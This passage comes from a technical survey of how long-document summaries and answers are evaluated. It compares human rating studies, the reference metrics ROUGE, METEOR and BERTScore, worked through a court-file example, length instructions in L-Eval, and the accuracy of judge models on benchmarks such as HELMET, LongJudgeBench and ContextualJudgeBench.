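The sources in that experiment were only about 3,000 to 5,000 words long. For *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) used whole books, averaging 121,000 tokens, and hired people who had already read them for pleasure. Fourteen readers covered 26 books, nearly all published in 2023 or 2024 so that models were unlikely to have seen them in training. Each reader checked the claims in five models' summaries of a book, with the full text open and searchable, and earned $200 for about eleven hours' work.

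The readers judged 3,158 claims. They found about 90 percent of the claims by Claude 3 Opus faithful, compared with 78 percent for GPT-4 and 70 percent for Mixtral. The same person rated all five summaries of a book, so a strict reader would lower every model's score, not just one. Kim and colleagues found a second reader for two of the books. The two readers agreed on 91.3 percent of 115 claims, with a kappa of 0.62.

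In *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs*, Deng, Lee and colleagues (2025) object that people who judge a book from memory can check only its surface. The worry is reasonable, but Kim's readers quoted evidence from the book for all but 107 claims. They found broad claims harder. One reader could tell at once whether a claim about a book's themes was true, but had trouble finding a sentence to prove it.

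Deng and colleagues ask questions about one passage at a time, so the rater needs to read only the 4,000 tokens that the question came from, while the model reads a whole novel. The work was still too hard for crowd workers. When three of them voted on whether a sentence was supported, the majority agreed with the experts only 67.8 percent of the time. The method also can't cover a question such as "What happened in this case?", whose answer is spread over the whole file.

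Chang and colleagues showed raters only the summary, not the source document. The raters marked every passage that confused them and wrote down the question it raised, such as who a "mysterious man" was. This took about half an hour per summary and produced 1,193 marked passages. The method measures coherence, so a clear but entirely false summary would score well.

| Study | What people judged | Cost | Agreement |
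|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues, 2025 | 600 key facts and 600 summary sentences, from 16 novels | Over $30 an hour for experts | Crowd majority matched experts on 86.8% of facts and 67.8% of sentences |
| Kim and colleagues, 2024 | 3,158 claims in 130 summaries of 26 books | $5,200 | 91.3%, kappa 0.62, on 115 claims |
| Chang and colleagues, 2023 | Coherence of 200 summaries of 100 books | $3,000 and 100 hours | Another rater upheld 79.7% of marked passages |
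| Krishna and colleagues, 2023 | Every clause of 120 summaries | $15 to $16.50 an hour | Fleiss' kappa 0.74 for stories, 0.53 for biomedical papers |

The lawyers on the case have already read the court file and would be excellent raters. But they cost far more than $200 for eleven hours, and each side has its own view of what a fair summary should say.

### What raters miss

Omissions are harder to find than false claims because nothing in a summary shows what it leaves out. Kim's readers complained of omissions in 52 percent of the summaries by Claude 3 Opus and 85 percent of those by GPT-3.5 Turbo. These complaints came from general comments, and the readers did not list everything missing, so the true rates may be higher. Chang's raters could notice an omission only if it left something in the summary unexplained. If a summary of the court file never mentioned the client's counterclaim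 and still made sense, they would have had nothing to mark.

A list of facts to look for helps raters a great deal. Deng's crowd workers were much better at deciding whether a given fact appeared in a summary (86.8 percent) than whether a sentence was true. But someone has to write the list, and checking it takes time. In *LongRecall* (2025), which compares facts in an answer with those in a reference, human checks took three minutes or more per example. Chen and colleagues needed two independent checkers to find gaps in LongBench Pro's answer keys, and an expert to settle disputes.

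Raters also overlook errors. In *STORYSUMM* (2024), which compared ways of checking story summaries, experts found 19 unfaithful summaries that the ordinary raters had passed, but missed 11 that those raters had caught. One careful reading is evidently not enough to show that a summary has no errors.

Style makes this worse. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) reports that crowd workers spotted fewer of the factual errors in answers when models were instructed to be more assertive. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (2024) argues that fluent prose has a similar effect, because people tend to believe what is easy to read. It also warns that the same person may rate the same item differently later. Verdicts on claims seem more consistent over time. Kim and colleagues matched 46 claims from the first summaries their readers checked to claims in the last ones, and the readers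 had given both claims in every pair the same label.

Better training can help more with choosing raters than with settling doubtful cases. In Krishna's qualification test, crowd workers detected planted errors with 62 percent accuracy, while freelancers with professional writing experience reached 90 percent. But if a summary says that the client accepted a delay, and the file shows only that the client did not object for a month, two good lawyers could disagree about whether the claim is supported. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) therefore lets raters mark a sentence as ambiguous, which is more informative than a forced choice.

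### How much rating is enough

Most studies are small. Among the 284 papers that Mei and colleagues read in full, the median study that reported its size had 170 rated samples, and no paper used a power analysis to choose the number. With 170 pairwise comparisons, the margin of error is about 7.5 percentage points either way, so a model that people prefer 55 percent of the time may be no better than the other model. Large samples can also mislead, because their ratings may not be independent. The 3,158 claims in FABLES come from only 26 books, and ratings of claims about the same book are likely to be affected by the same difficulties in the text and the same reader's habits.

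The Gray Zone researchers found that locating evidence took most of their raters' time, and they built a tool that highlights the relevant sentences in the source. Krishna and colleagues tested highlighting and saw almost no benefit. Raters judged clauses with 93 percent accuracy without highlights and 92 percent with automatic ones, and took slightly longer with them. Highlights did speed up the first five clauses, before raters knew the story. They might help more with a document of 100,000 words, which nobody can keep in mind, but this experiment doesn't show whether they do.

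Rating only part of each summary works better. When Krishna and colleagues kept a random half of the verdicts, the scores had a Kendall's tau of 0.78 to 0.89 with the full scores. Some of that agreement is automatic, since the full scores include the same verdicts. The spread between raters also grew by 30 to 40 percent. Still, a tester could cover twice as many summaries of the same document for the same money, and the raters would have to read the document only once.

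Checking only half of a summary's claims is riskier when errors are rare. If one of twenty claims is false, a rater who checks a random half has an even chance of missing it and giving the summary full marks. Krishna and colleagues didn't consider this a serious problem in 2023 because the summaries they studied were full of errors. They also gave each of the three raters a different random half, which reduces the chance that all of them miss the false claim to one in eight.

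## ROUGE, METEOR and BERTScore for similarity to a reference

Human ratings cost too much to repeat every time a developer changes a model. A cheaper option is to have someone write a reference answer once, then use a program to measure how closely each new output resembles it. ROUGE and token-level F1 count shared words, METEOR also accepts related words, and BERTScore compares numerical representations of words. Using any of these metrics to judge quality requires assuming that an output resembling a good answer is itself good.

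A single sentence from a summary of the court file casts doubt on that assumption. The reference reads "the court dismissed the appeal in May". One model writes "the court upheld the appeal in May", which is false because upholding an appeal means granting it. Another writes "judges threw out the challenge", which is true but omits the month.

### Counting shared words

Chin-Yew Lin introduced ROUGE in 2004 to evaluate summaries. ROUGE-N counts n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words:

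recall = shared n-grams / n-grams in the reference,

precision = shared n-grams / n-grams in the output.

An n-gram that occurs twice in one text and once in the other counts as shared only once. ROUGE began as a measure of recall, but researchers now usually report F1, which combines recall and precision. For single words (ROUGE-1), the false sentence shares six of its seven words with the seven-word reference, so it scores 6/7, or 0.86. For pairs of adjacent words (ROUGE-2), four of six match, so it scores 0.67.

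ROUGE-L looks for the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that series has *L* words, the reference *r* and the output *o*, then

ROUGE-L = 2*L* / (*r* + *o*).

The false sentence shares the words "the court the appeal in May" with the reference, in the same order, so it scores 12/14, or 0.86. The true paraphrase shares only "the" and scores 2/12, or 0.17.

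Token-level F1 comes from research on short answers. *SQuAD* (2016) removes punctuation and articles, ignores word order, and computes F1 over the remaining words. If a question has several reference answers, the highest score counts. The false sentence scores 0.80. The true paraphrase scores 0 because it shares only an article with the reference.

### METEOR: stems, synonyms and word order

Banerjee and Lavie (2005) designed METEOR to match words less literally. It links the words of the two texts in three passes, starting with identical words, then words with the same stem, such as "appeals" and "appealed", and finally synonyms from WordNet, a database of English vocabulary. Each word can have at most one link. When several sets of links are possible, METEOR chooses the largest and breaks ties by choosing the set with the fewest crossing links.

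It then computes precision *P* and recall *R* from the links and combines them with most of the weight on recall:

F-mean = 10*PR* / (*R* + 9*P*).

The last step is a penalty for broken word order. A chunk is a run of linked words that are adjacent in both texts, and

penalty = 0.5 × (chunks / linked words)³,

METEOR = F-mean × (1 − penalty).

The false sentence has six linked words in two chunks, "the court" and "the appeal in May". Its F-mean is 0.86, the penalty is 0.02 and the METEOR score is 0.84. The true paraphrase has only one linked word, "the", so its single chunk gets the full penalty of 0.5. Its score is 0.07, even lower than its ROUGE-L score.

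The synonym step doesn't help much here. METEOR matches single words, so it can't match "threw out" with "dismissed". Even if WordNet paired "judges" with "court" and "challenge" with "appeal", the paraphrase would score at most 0.38.

METEOR penalizes long outputs only lightly because it gives more weight to recall than to precision. An output that contains every word of the reference but is twice as long has an F-mean of 0.91, while an output half as long as the reference, with every word correct, has an F-mean of 0.53. F1 would be 0.67 for both.

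Banerjee and Lavie had good reason for weighting recall heavily. They tested METEOR on translations into English, with four reference translations for each sentence. Across seven systems translating from Chinese, the correlation with human scores was 0.94 for recall alone, 0.75 for precision and 0.96 for the full METEOR score. But a translator has little freedom to pad the text, while a model answering a question about a court file can write at any length. Those correlations are also for whole systems. For individual sentences from Chinese, METEOR's average correlation was only 0.33, so it was much better at ranking systems than at judging single translations.

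### BERTScore: similar words in similar contexts

*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) compares embeddings instead of matching words. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a token, and a language model called an encoder computes it from the token and the words around it. The similarity of two embeddings is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

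The computation has three steps:

1. The encoder turns every token of the reference and of the output into an embedding.
2. For each reference token, the program finds the most similar output token. The average of these similarities is the recall. Doing the same from the output's side gives the precision.
3. The score is the F1 of the two.

Similarities depend on the encoder, so these numbers are invented. Suppose identical words in the court sentences have a similarity of 0.98, and "upheld" and "dismissed" have 0.85. The false sentence then scores (6 × 0.98 + 0.85) / 7, or 0.96. For the true paraphrase, suppose "court" matches "judges" at 0.75, "dismissed" matches "threw" at 0.75, "appeal" matches "challenge" at 0.80, each "the" matches its counterpart at 0.85, and the best matches for "in" and "May" are only 0.60 and 0.50. These values average to a recall of 0.73. If precision is 0.75,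 the score is 0.74.

| Score | "the court upheld the appeal in May" (false) | "judges threw out the challenge" (true) |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.86 | 0.17 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.67 | 0 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.86 | 0.17 |
| Token-level F1 | 0.80 | 0 |
| METEOR | 0.84 | 0.07 |
| BERTScore (invented similarities) | 0.96 | 0.74 |

BERTScore scores the paraphrase far higher than the other metrics do, but it still scores the false sentence higher than the paraphrase. A better encoder wouldn't change that. Even if it assigned "upheld" and "dismissed" a similarity of 0, the false sentence would score 0.84, because the metric averages over all the words and only one is wrong.

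BERTScore is more useful when a wrong answer differs from the reference in several words. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the reference is "people like foreign cars", and METEOR scores "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars". Zhang and colleagues designed BERTScore to avoid such errors.

BERTScore can also weight words by rarity, with each word's weight equal to −log of the share of references that contain it. In the court example, this would reduce the influence of "the" and "in", but it could also penalize the paraphrase even more for omitting "May". If half of a court's reference summaries contain "dismissed" and a tenth contain "May", the month has over three times the weight of the verb.

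The evidence for BERTScore comes from the outputs of 363 systems that translated sentences or described pictures. In translation, BERTScore's correlation with human scores of whole systems was at least 0.967 in twelve of fourteen language directions. For Turkish to English, which had only five systems, it was 0.499. These results do not establish how well BERTScore evaluates a summary of a 45,000-word file.

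### What long documents add

A longer source gives a summarizer more facts to choose from. Suppose a 200-word summary has room for ten facts. If a short judgment contains twelve facts worth reporting, two lawyers who each picked ten at random would share about eight. If a court file contains thirty, they would share about three. Real lawyers would agree more often than random choice predicts, but two good summaries still tend to be less similar as the document grows. A low ROUGE score may therefore mean only that the model chose different facts from the person who wrote the reference. Using several references and keeping the best score reduces the problem, but someone has to read the whole file to write each reference.

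Even short human answers to the same question vary. SQuAD has at least three human answers per question, and scoring one of them against the others gave a token-level F1 of 86.8 percent. Most of the mismatches came from optional words, as in "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough". Human summaries of a novel would surely agree much less.

A single wrong word also lowers ROUGE-1 less in a longer output. "Upheld" lowers the seven-word sentence's score by a seventh. In a 200-word summary that otherwise copies the reference, the same word lowers the score only from 1 to 0.995, although the error would make the summary useless to a lawyer.

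BERTScore also has a problem with long texts, because BERT-type encoders usually accept at most 512 tokens, or about 380 words. A 1,000-word summary doesn't fit, and if the software cuts off the excess, a mistake in the last paragraph can't affect the score. The tester can instead split both texts into pieces, but then has to decide which pieces to compare with each other.

BERTScore also lets many output tokens match the same reference token. If the reference says "the court dismissed the appeal in May" once and a model writes it three times in a row, the output would score close to 1, because every token closely matches one in the reference. ROUGE-1 would be 0.50, because each reference word counts only once. This matters for long outputs, where a model may repeat itself.

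A correct answer can score low just because it is long. If an answer of *n* words contains all *k* words of the reference, its F1 can't exceed 2*k* / (*k* + *n*). For a four-word reference and a correct answer that is 135 words longer, the limit is 8/143, or about 0.06.

### Telling the model how long to be

Models did run over by that much in 2023, when An and colleagues tested a simple fix for L-Eval. They added a sentence to each question giving the length of the reference answer, such as "We need a 50-word summary".

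Here are the results for four models on NQ, a set of questions people typed into Google, with long Wikipedia pages as the documents. The win rate is the share of comparisons with GPT-3.5 Turbo that each model won, as judged by GPT-4.

| Model | Token-level F1, plain question | F1, length given | Words over the reference, plain | Words over, length given | Win rate, plain | Win rate, length given |
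|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-100k | 9.84 | 57.76 | 135 | 1 | 56.19 | 51.00 |
| ChatGLM2-32k | 31.45 | 37.94 | 3 | −1 | 33.71 | 33.71 |
| Llama 2 13B | 8.29 | 35.43 | 90 | 6 | 38.99 | 41.07 |
| Longchat 7B | 8.83 | 20.21 | 105 | 37 | 32.33 | 35.00 |

With plain questions, ChatGLM2 had three times Claude's F1, mainly because it wrote short answers. When the questions gave the answer length, Claude was 20 points ahead, which fits the judge's preference for Claude in both conditions. Claude's F1 rose by 48 points while its win rate fell by five, so the rise in F1 can't mean that its answers became six times as good. The lower win rate doesn't prove that they became worse, because judge models tend to favour long answers and Claude may only have lost that advantage. On summaries of hotel reviews, giving the length raised Claude's win rate from 45.65 to 61.40.

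An and colleagues then compared the metrics with human ratings. Seven models answered 85 open-ended questions about 12 documents, once with the question alone and once with the answer length also specified. Three doctoral students who worked on long-context models rated every answer from 1 to 5.

| Model | Human rating, plain | Human rating, length given | ROUGE-L, plain | ROUGE-L, length given |
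|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-100k | 3.08 | 4.04 | 19.59 | 31.57 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, 16,000-token window | 3.00 | 3.58 | 25.96 | 32.93 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, 4,000-token window | 2.89 | 3.30 | 24.88 | 30.75 |
| Llama 2 13B | 2.31 | 3.15 | 18.10 | 30.90 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.86 | 2.96 | 17.72 | 28.48 |
| Vicuna 7B | 1.84 | 2.21 | 17.90 | 19.40 |
| Longchat 7B | 1.72 | 2.28 | 15.73 | 20.81 |

They report that Kendall's tau between ROUGE-L and the human ratings rose from 0.5 to 0.8. The scores in the table give a smaller rise, from 0.71 to 0.81. Token-level F1, which they also computed, went from 0.52 to 0.81, so the reported rise matches F1 better than ROUGE-L.

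Seven models make only 21 pairs. ROUGE-L put three pairs in the wrong order with plain questions and two with length instructions, so the improvement amounts to one pair. An and colleagues also conclude that, without length instructions, every automatic metric except the GPT-4 judge fails to correlate with human judgment. This is too strong for ROUGE-L, because two unrelated scores would reach its tau of 0.71 on seven models only about 1.5 percent of the time.

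We also can't credit the whole improvement to fairer scoring, because the answers changed too. The students rated all seven models 0.37 to 1.10 points higher when the length was given. With plain questions, the top three models were within 0.19 points of each other, which makes it hard for any metric to rank them correctly, but giving the length widened that spread to 0.74 points.

With the length instruction, Claude no longer loses to weaker models just because it explains its answers. An and colleagues argue that a benchmark should test content, since a user can easily ask for a shorter answer. That seems right for most purposes.

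But ROUGE-L still measures wording. With the length given, it ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo above Claude, although the students gave 120 top marks to Claude and 73 to GPT-3.5. Llama 2 13B's ROUGE-L score was also less than a point below Claude's, while the students' ratings of the two differed by 0.89 on a five-point scale. Giving the length doesn't help with the court example either, since "upheld" and "dismissed" are each one word.

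Users rarely know how long the right answer should be, and a request for two words hints that the answer is a name or a date. Some models also can't follow a length instruction. Longchat still ran 37 words over on NQ, and its excess on meeting summaries grew from 40 words to 70. Its low scores partly reflect poor control of length, which may matter to a user but differs from misreading the document. Testers who specify a length should therefore also report the actual output lengths. The experiment didn't include METEOR or BERTScore, so we can't assume that either would benefit equally.

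### The same metric in different software

Two papers can report different ROUGE-L scores for the same summaries. Grusky (2023), in *Rogue Scores*, reviewed 2,834 papers that used ROUGE and found that only 20 percent gave enough detail to reproduce the evaluation. Grusky also tested 17 software packages against Lin's original program, and all but one made scoring errors.

To measure the effect of the settings, Grusky scored the same summaries of news articles in different ways:

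| Change in method | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce words to their stems | +1.68 | +1.31 |
| Remove common words such as "the" | −2.21 | −0.99 |
| Don't split the summary into sentences | 0 | −11.17 |
| Report recall instead of F1 | +10.88 | +9.92 |
| Average difference between the top five models, for comparison | 0.50 | 0.53 |

Sentence splitting has such a large effect because Lin's program looks for common subsequences one sentence at a time. Suppose the reference is "The builder gave notice in March. The court dismissed the appeal in May", and a model writes the same two sentences in reverse order. With splitting, ROUGE-L is 1. Without it, the program treats each summary as one 13-word sentence, and the longest common subsequence is seven words, so the score is 0.54. Splitting makes no difference for a one-sentence answer, but a summary of a long document usually has many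 sentences.

In L-Eval, the ROUGE-L scores of the best model and Llama 2 7B differed by less than five points when the models were told how long the answer should be. Failing to split the text into sentences before scoring could lower a score by more than twice that much. ROUGE scores are therefore comparable only when the same program computed them all with the same settings.

### What these metrics are still good for

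ROUGE, METEOR and BERTScore are cheap enough to run after every change to a model. In 2023, An and colleagues estimated that having GPT-4 judge the answers on four of L-Eval's datasets would cost about $100, while ROUGE costs almost nothing to run.

A developer can save a model's summaries of 200 documents and compare them with new ones after updating the software that runs the model. If the new summaries are much less similar to the old ones than usual, something has changed, and a person should check. The developer is only testing for similarity, so the objections about truth and choice of facts matter much less. ROUGE-L can also expose large failures. In the L-Eval experiment with the length given, the two models that people rated lowest scored 19 and 21, and all the others scored at least 28.

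Short factual answers are the other good use for these metrics, because there are fewer acceptable ways to write them. But *Quasar* (2017), a pair of question-answering datasets, reports that human testers lost marks for entering "0" where the key had "zero". *Quasar* describes the scores as far from perfect but suggests that comparisons between systems could still be meaningful. Such comparisons depend on the systems writing in a similar style.

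A recent test of memory systems shows how much style can matter. These systems store past conversations and retrieve passages from which a language model writes an answer. Yehia, Abdelkareem and colleagues (2026), in *Mem++*, compared several of them on dialogues of about 24,000 tokens each, using F1, a judge model and BLEU-1, which is mainly a measure of word precision. These are their results on questions about time for Mem++ and a rival system called Nemori:

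| Model that writes the answers | F1, Mem++ | F1, Nemori | Judge score, Mem++ | Judge score, Nemori |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 41.7 | 57.7 | 81.4 | 77.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 56.9 | 56.7 | 76.9 | 71.0 |

With GPT-4.1 mini, Mem++ was 16 points behind Nemori on F1 but ahead on the judge's score. With GPT-4o mini, the two had nearly the same F1. Yehia and colleagues plausibly attribute the gap to phrasing. If the key is "14 March" and the model writes "He gave notice on the fourteenth of March", token-level F1 is only 0.22. Nemori's scores also come from an earlier paper, whose prompt may have asked for answers in a different form. F1 would have been more useful if one team had run both systems with the same prompt.

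Comparing versions of a single model avoids some of these problems. In *BOS Summary*, Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (November 2026) used token-level F1 on QuAC, a set of conversational questions about short texts. Asking Llama 3.1 8B to reason before answering raised its F1 from 17.3 to 19.2. The standard deviations were about 1.5, so this is weak evidence of an improvement.

In the same comparison, a second score fell instead, from 51.6 to 42.7. Zhu and colleagues describe this score as exact match, but it probably follows a looser rule. An answer that matches exactly also has an F1 of 1, so the average F1 can't be lower than the rate of exact matches.

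BERTScore is still used for longer texts. *Instructor-Worker Large Language Model System for Policy Recommendation* (2025), which had models analyse air quality during the Los Angeles wildfires of January 2025, used it to compare generated text with a reference and cited its high correlation with human judgment. The original evidence for that correlation came from translated sentences and picture captions, which are much shorter than a policy analysis and leave the writer less choice about what to include. The researchers could test the metric by scoring a second expert's analysis of the same data against the reference. If that analysis scored no higher than the model's, BERTScore would be of little use for measuring how far the model falls short of an expert.

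## Judge models and claim-by-claim checks

Unlike ROUGE or BERTScore, a judge model can detect that upholding an appeal is the opposite of dismissing it. The reliability of its grades depends on the judgement required and the text it is given.

### Comparing two answers

L-Eval's judge, which compares each answer with one by GPT-3.5 Turbo, also gets the question and the reference answer, and it can declare a tie. An and colleagues then swap the two answers and ask again, so 96 questions give 192 rounds. A tie counts as half a win:

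win rate = (wins + ties / 2) / rounds.

Claude 1.3 won 96 of 192 rounds and tied 42, for a win rate of 60.9 percent with each tie counted as half a win. In a small test with GPT-4 as the judge, GPT-4 ranked seven models in the same order as the human raters once the questions gave the length of the reference answer.

A win rate depends on the opponent. A model from 2026 would probably beat GPT-3.5 Turbo in nearly every round, so two strong models would both score close to 100. A stronger opponent would separate them, but then nobody could compare their scores with older results.

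### Grading against a reference answer

Yen and colleagues avoid the need for an opponent in HELMET. For questions about books and film scripts, they give GPT-4o the question, the reference answers and the model's answer, and ask for two marks. Correctness runs from 0 to 3:

- 0: the answer disagrees with the reference.
- 1: it is partly right, for example with the right date but the wrong person.
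- 2: it is right but adds something irrelevant.
- 3: it is right and relevant throughout.

Fluency is 1 for a coherent answer and 0 for one that is incoherent, repetitive or incomplete. The score is

100 × (correctness / 3) × fluency.

Suppose the question is when the builder gave notice and to whom, and the reference answer is "14 March, to the architect". The answer "On 14 March, to the client" scores 33, and "The builder notified the architect on 14 March" scores 100.

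Multiplying by fluency means that a fluency mark of 0 makes the whole score 0. HELMET's summary score uses the same rule. Under it, a Mistral output that repeated one sentence about grammar hundreds of times got 0 from the judge, compared with 12.3 on ROUGE-L. But a good summary that runs out of output tokens in its last sentence could also get 0, so testers should report how often fluency caused a zero score.

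### Checking claim by claim

For summaries, Yen and colleagues break the grading into small decisions:

1. GPT-4o splits the reference summary into short claims.
2. It checks whether the model's summary supports each claim. The share of supported claims is the recall.
3. It checks whether the reference supports each sentence of the model's summary. The share of supported sentences is the precision.
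4. A program computes F1 from the two and multiplies it by fluency.

Suppose the reference summary of the court file contains ten claims, and the model's summary supports six of them. Recall is then 0.60. The reference supports six of the model's eight sentences, so precision is 0.75. Claim-level F1 is 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / 1.35, or 0.67, and the summary scores 67 out of 100 if it is fluent.

Because precision counts sentences, it depends on how the model divides up its text. If the model joined its two unsupported sentences with "and", six of its seven sentences would be supported, and precision would rise to 0.86 without any change in content. Splitting the output into claims as well would prevent this, but it would add another step in which the judge could make mistakes.

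The splitting itself seems reliable. Yen and colleagues checked 105 claims from 25 summaries of legal cases and found them all correct, though GPT-4o had missed a possible key point in one summary. They then compared its verdicts with their own on ten summaries of novels and ten of legal cases:

| Summaries | Kappa for precision | Kappa for recall |
|---|---|---|
| Novels | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Legal cases | 0.83 | 0.72 |

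GPT-4o and people disagreed mostly about claims that the summary only partly supported. For example, if a claim named a government department and the summary left out the name, GPT-4o tended to accept the summary, while people tended to reject it.

These figures are high, but the sample is small. For recall, the researchers checked five claims per summary, or 50 for the novels. If half of those claims had support, a kappa of 0.76 would mean agreement on 44 of the 50, and the kappa would have a margin of error of about 0.18. The summaries also came from only two models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B.

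More importantly, the people and the judge both compared a summary with a reference, not with the novel. The kappas therefore show that GPT-4o can compare two short texts much as people do, but not that a high-scoring summary is true to the book.

### When the judge doesn't have the document

In the example above, the reference did not support two of the model's eight sentences. Suppose one says that the client filed a counterclaim, which is true but missing from the reference, and the other says that the builder went bankrupt, which is false. A judge with only the reference would mark both as unsupported. If it also had the court file, it would mark the counterclaim sentence as supported, and precision would rise from 0.75 to 0.88.

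As with ROUGE, the problem grows with the length of the document. It probably explains part of GPT-4o's low score on novels, where it earned only 32.9 out of 100 with inputs of 128,000 tokens. (Many of the novels were also longer than that, so it didn't get the endings.)

In 2023, when An and colleagues used GPT-4 as a judge for L-Eval, the documents did not fit into its context window. They feared that it would reward long answers for details it couldn't check, so they told it not to count details missing from the reference answer as an advantage. As a result, even true details earn no credit if the reference lacks them. HELMET's grading instructions are more generous and don't penalize extra details that are relevant to the question. A model asked when a builder sent a notice could correctly answer "14 March", wrongly add that the notice went by registered letter when it was actually emailed,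 and still earn full marks. Neither rule gives the judge a way to check whether the extra details are true.

For the legal cases, Yen and colleagues reduce the problem by using two reference summaries. They take the claims for recall from a short summary and have the judge check precision against a long one, which is more likely to contain the true details that a model adds. *Gavel* (2026), a method for evaluating summaries of legal cases, uses a checklist of facts and scores facts outside the checklist separately. On average, 11 percent of a human reference summary falls outside the checklist. *Gavel* also has an agent that fills in the checklist directly from the court documents, so a human reference isn't needed.

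Context windows are now large enough that a tester can often give the judge the whole document. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) does this, and also gives the judge six summaries in random order. The judge must first verify each claim against the source, and may use credible outside references for general knowledge.

Only this arrangement can both credit the counterclaim and reject the bankruptcy. One of its two drawbacks is that checking 20 claims separately against the court file means processing 1.2 million tokens, compared with about 5,000 for checking them against a 200-word reference. A tester could avoid most of that processing by using the reference first and looking up only the unsupported sentences in the file.

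The other drawback is that the judge now needs the ability being tested. If it misses the counterclaim on page 71, it will mark down a model that found it. Checking is easier than summarizing because the claim specifies what to look for. But a judge that reads less accurately than the model it grades will report some errors the model didn't make.

### How accurate are judges?

Researchers test judge models by comparing their decisions with those of human experts. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) built LongJudgeBench from six datasets of long outputs. The outputs include research reports, scientific surveys, creative writing, medical reviews and long worked solutions, and average about 9,250 tokens. Accuracy is usually the share of pairs that the judge ranks in the same order as the experts. For the worked solutions, it is the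 share of correct verdicts on the final answer.

The researchers tested seven models as judges, one of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning. Each judge worked without guidance, with a rubric (a written list of criteria), with reference material, and with both. The best of the 32 combinations was Qwen3-Max with reference material, at 67.2 percent. The average was 56.3 percent, which the researchers describe as only slightly above the 50 percent expected from choosing at random between two outputs.

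Comparing the judges' accuracy with chance makes them look worse than they are. When a judge gives two outputs the same score but the experts preferred one, the benchmark counts the tie as an error, while a random choice would be right half the time. On one set of research reports, Qwen3-32B without reasoning or guidance had an accuracy of only 37.6 percent, most likely because of ties. Its Kendall's tau with the experts was 0.27, which means it agreed with them more often than it contradicted them.

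The experts don't always agree with each other either. On the Chinese research reports, their agreement was 68.4 percent. Judge models with a rubric averaged 70.8 percent agreement with the experts' combined scores. The two figures may not be calculated the same way, but on this task the judge models seem to agree with the experts about as much as the experts agree with each other.

Rubrics and references help on some tasks and hurt on others. These are average accuracies over the eight judges, calculated from the results for each judge:

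| What the judge has to assess | No guidance | Rubric | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese research reports | 54.5 | 70.8 | 62.6 |
| Content of scientific surveys | 58.1 | 49.4 | 54.3 |
| Insight in medical reviews | 51.6 | 47.6 | 50.3 |
| Whether a final answer is correct | 54.9 | 54.7 | 81.7 |

The large gain in the last row is unsurprising, since the reference contains the right answer. Without that task, references raised average accuracy by only about two points. Fewer ties can't fully explain the rubric's gain on research reports, because the average rank correlation with the experts also rose, from 0.37 to 0.49. But a rubric lowered accuracy on surveys and medical reviews, so testers should check that it helps on their own task before relying on it.

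In one case, a user asked how to simulate an electric field around a molecule whose orientation was uncertain. The response ran to about 12,000 tokens, mostly general background, with a few sentences on the problem itself. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26 out of 10, while people gave it 5.87. Qwen3-Max may score generously in general, but Chen and colleagues think the broad coverage raised the response's score. Claim checking partly guards against this, because background that isn't in the reference lowers precision.

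### Order and length

LongJudgeBench contains long outputs, but judges don't have to check a summary against a long source. *Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) introduces ContextualJudgeBench, which has 2,000 pairs of answers and includes source texts, though these average only about 1,050 tokens. A judge must first prefer the answer that correctly refuses or correctly doesn't refuse, depending on whether the source contains the information needed. If that doesn't decide between the two, the judge must choose by faithfulness, then completeness, then conciseness.

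Every judge gets each pair twice, with the order reversed, and has to be right both times. Guessing would therefore score 25 percent. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024, did best of 20 models with 55.3 percent. Here are its results with those of GPT-4o, the model HELMET uses as its judge, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B:

| What makes one answer better | o1 | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
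| It answers, and the other wrongly refuses | 96.0 | 64.0 | 28.0 |
| It rightly refuses, and the other makes something up | 48.4 | 52.0 | 43.2 |
| More faithful summary | 59.2 | 50.8 | 34.8 |
| More complete summary | 63.7 | 56.2 | 41.0 |
| More concise summary | 27.0 | 22.5 | 21.3 |
| More concise answer to a question | 15.3 | 12.9 | 11.4 |
| Average of all eight tests | 55.3 | 45.8 | 29.7 |

When GPT-4o compared two summaries in both orders, it picked the more faithful one both times in only about half the cases, although it agreed closely with people when it checked single sentences for HELMET. The tasks differ too much to compare directly, but the results fit the idea that judge models do better with small, specific decisions.

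Xu and colleagues' conclusion that judges are inconsistent rather than consistently wrong holds for some judges but not for o1. It was right in at least one order for 68.3 percent of the pairs and in both orders for 55.3 percent, so its choice changed with the order for 13 percent and was wrong both times for nearly 32 percent. OffsetBias, a smaller model that its developers trained to judge, changed its choice for about 40 percent and was wrong both times for 27 percent.

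Swapping the order of the answers, as L-Eval does, is still worthwhile because it stops a model from gaining an advantage by always appearing first. But it counts an inconsistent preference as a tie, which doesn't show which answer is better, and it can't correct a judge that makes the same mistake in both orders.

Judge models can mistakenly prefer longer answers. In the conciseness test, the better answer averaged 116 tokens and the worse one 281. All three judges in the table scored below the 25 percent expected from guessing, so they were usually choosing the longer answer. Some of the padding was quoted directly from the source, so it was accurate but unnecessary. When Xu and colleagues told the judges exactly which criterion to apply, conciseness was one of the two areas that improved most, but the overall gains were small.

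Long answers were also generally harder to judge. When sources exceeded 1,000 tokens, six strong judges averaged 64 percent on answers of up to 32 tokens and 21 percent on answers of more than 256. The tests of conciseness contain many of the longest answers, so the mix of questions probably accounts for part of this drop.

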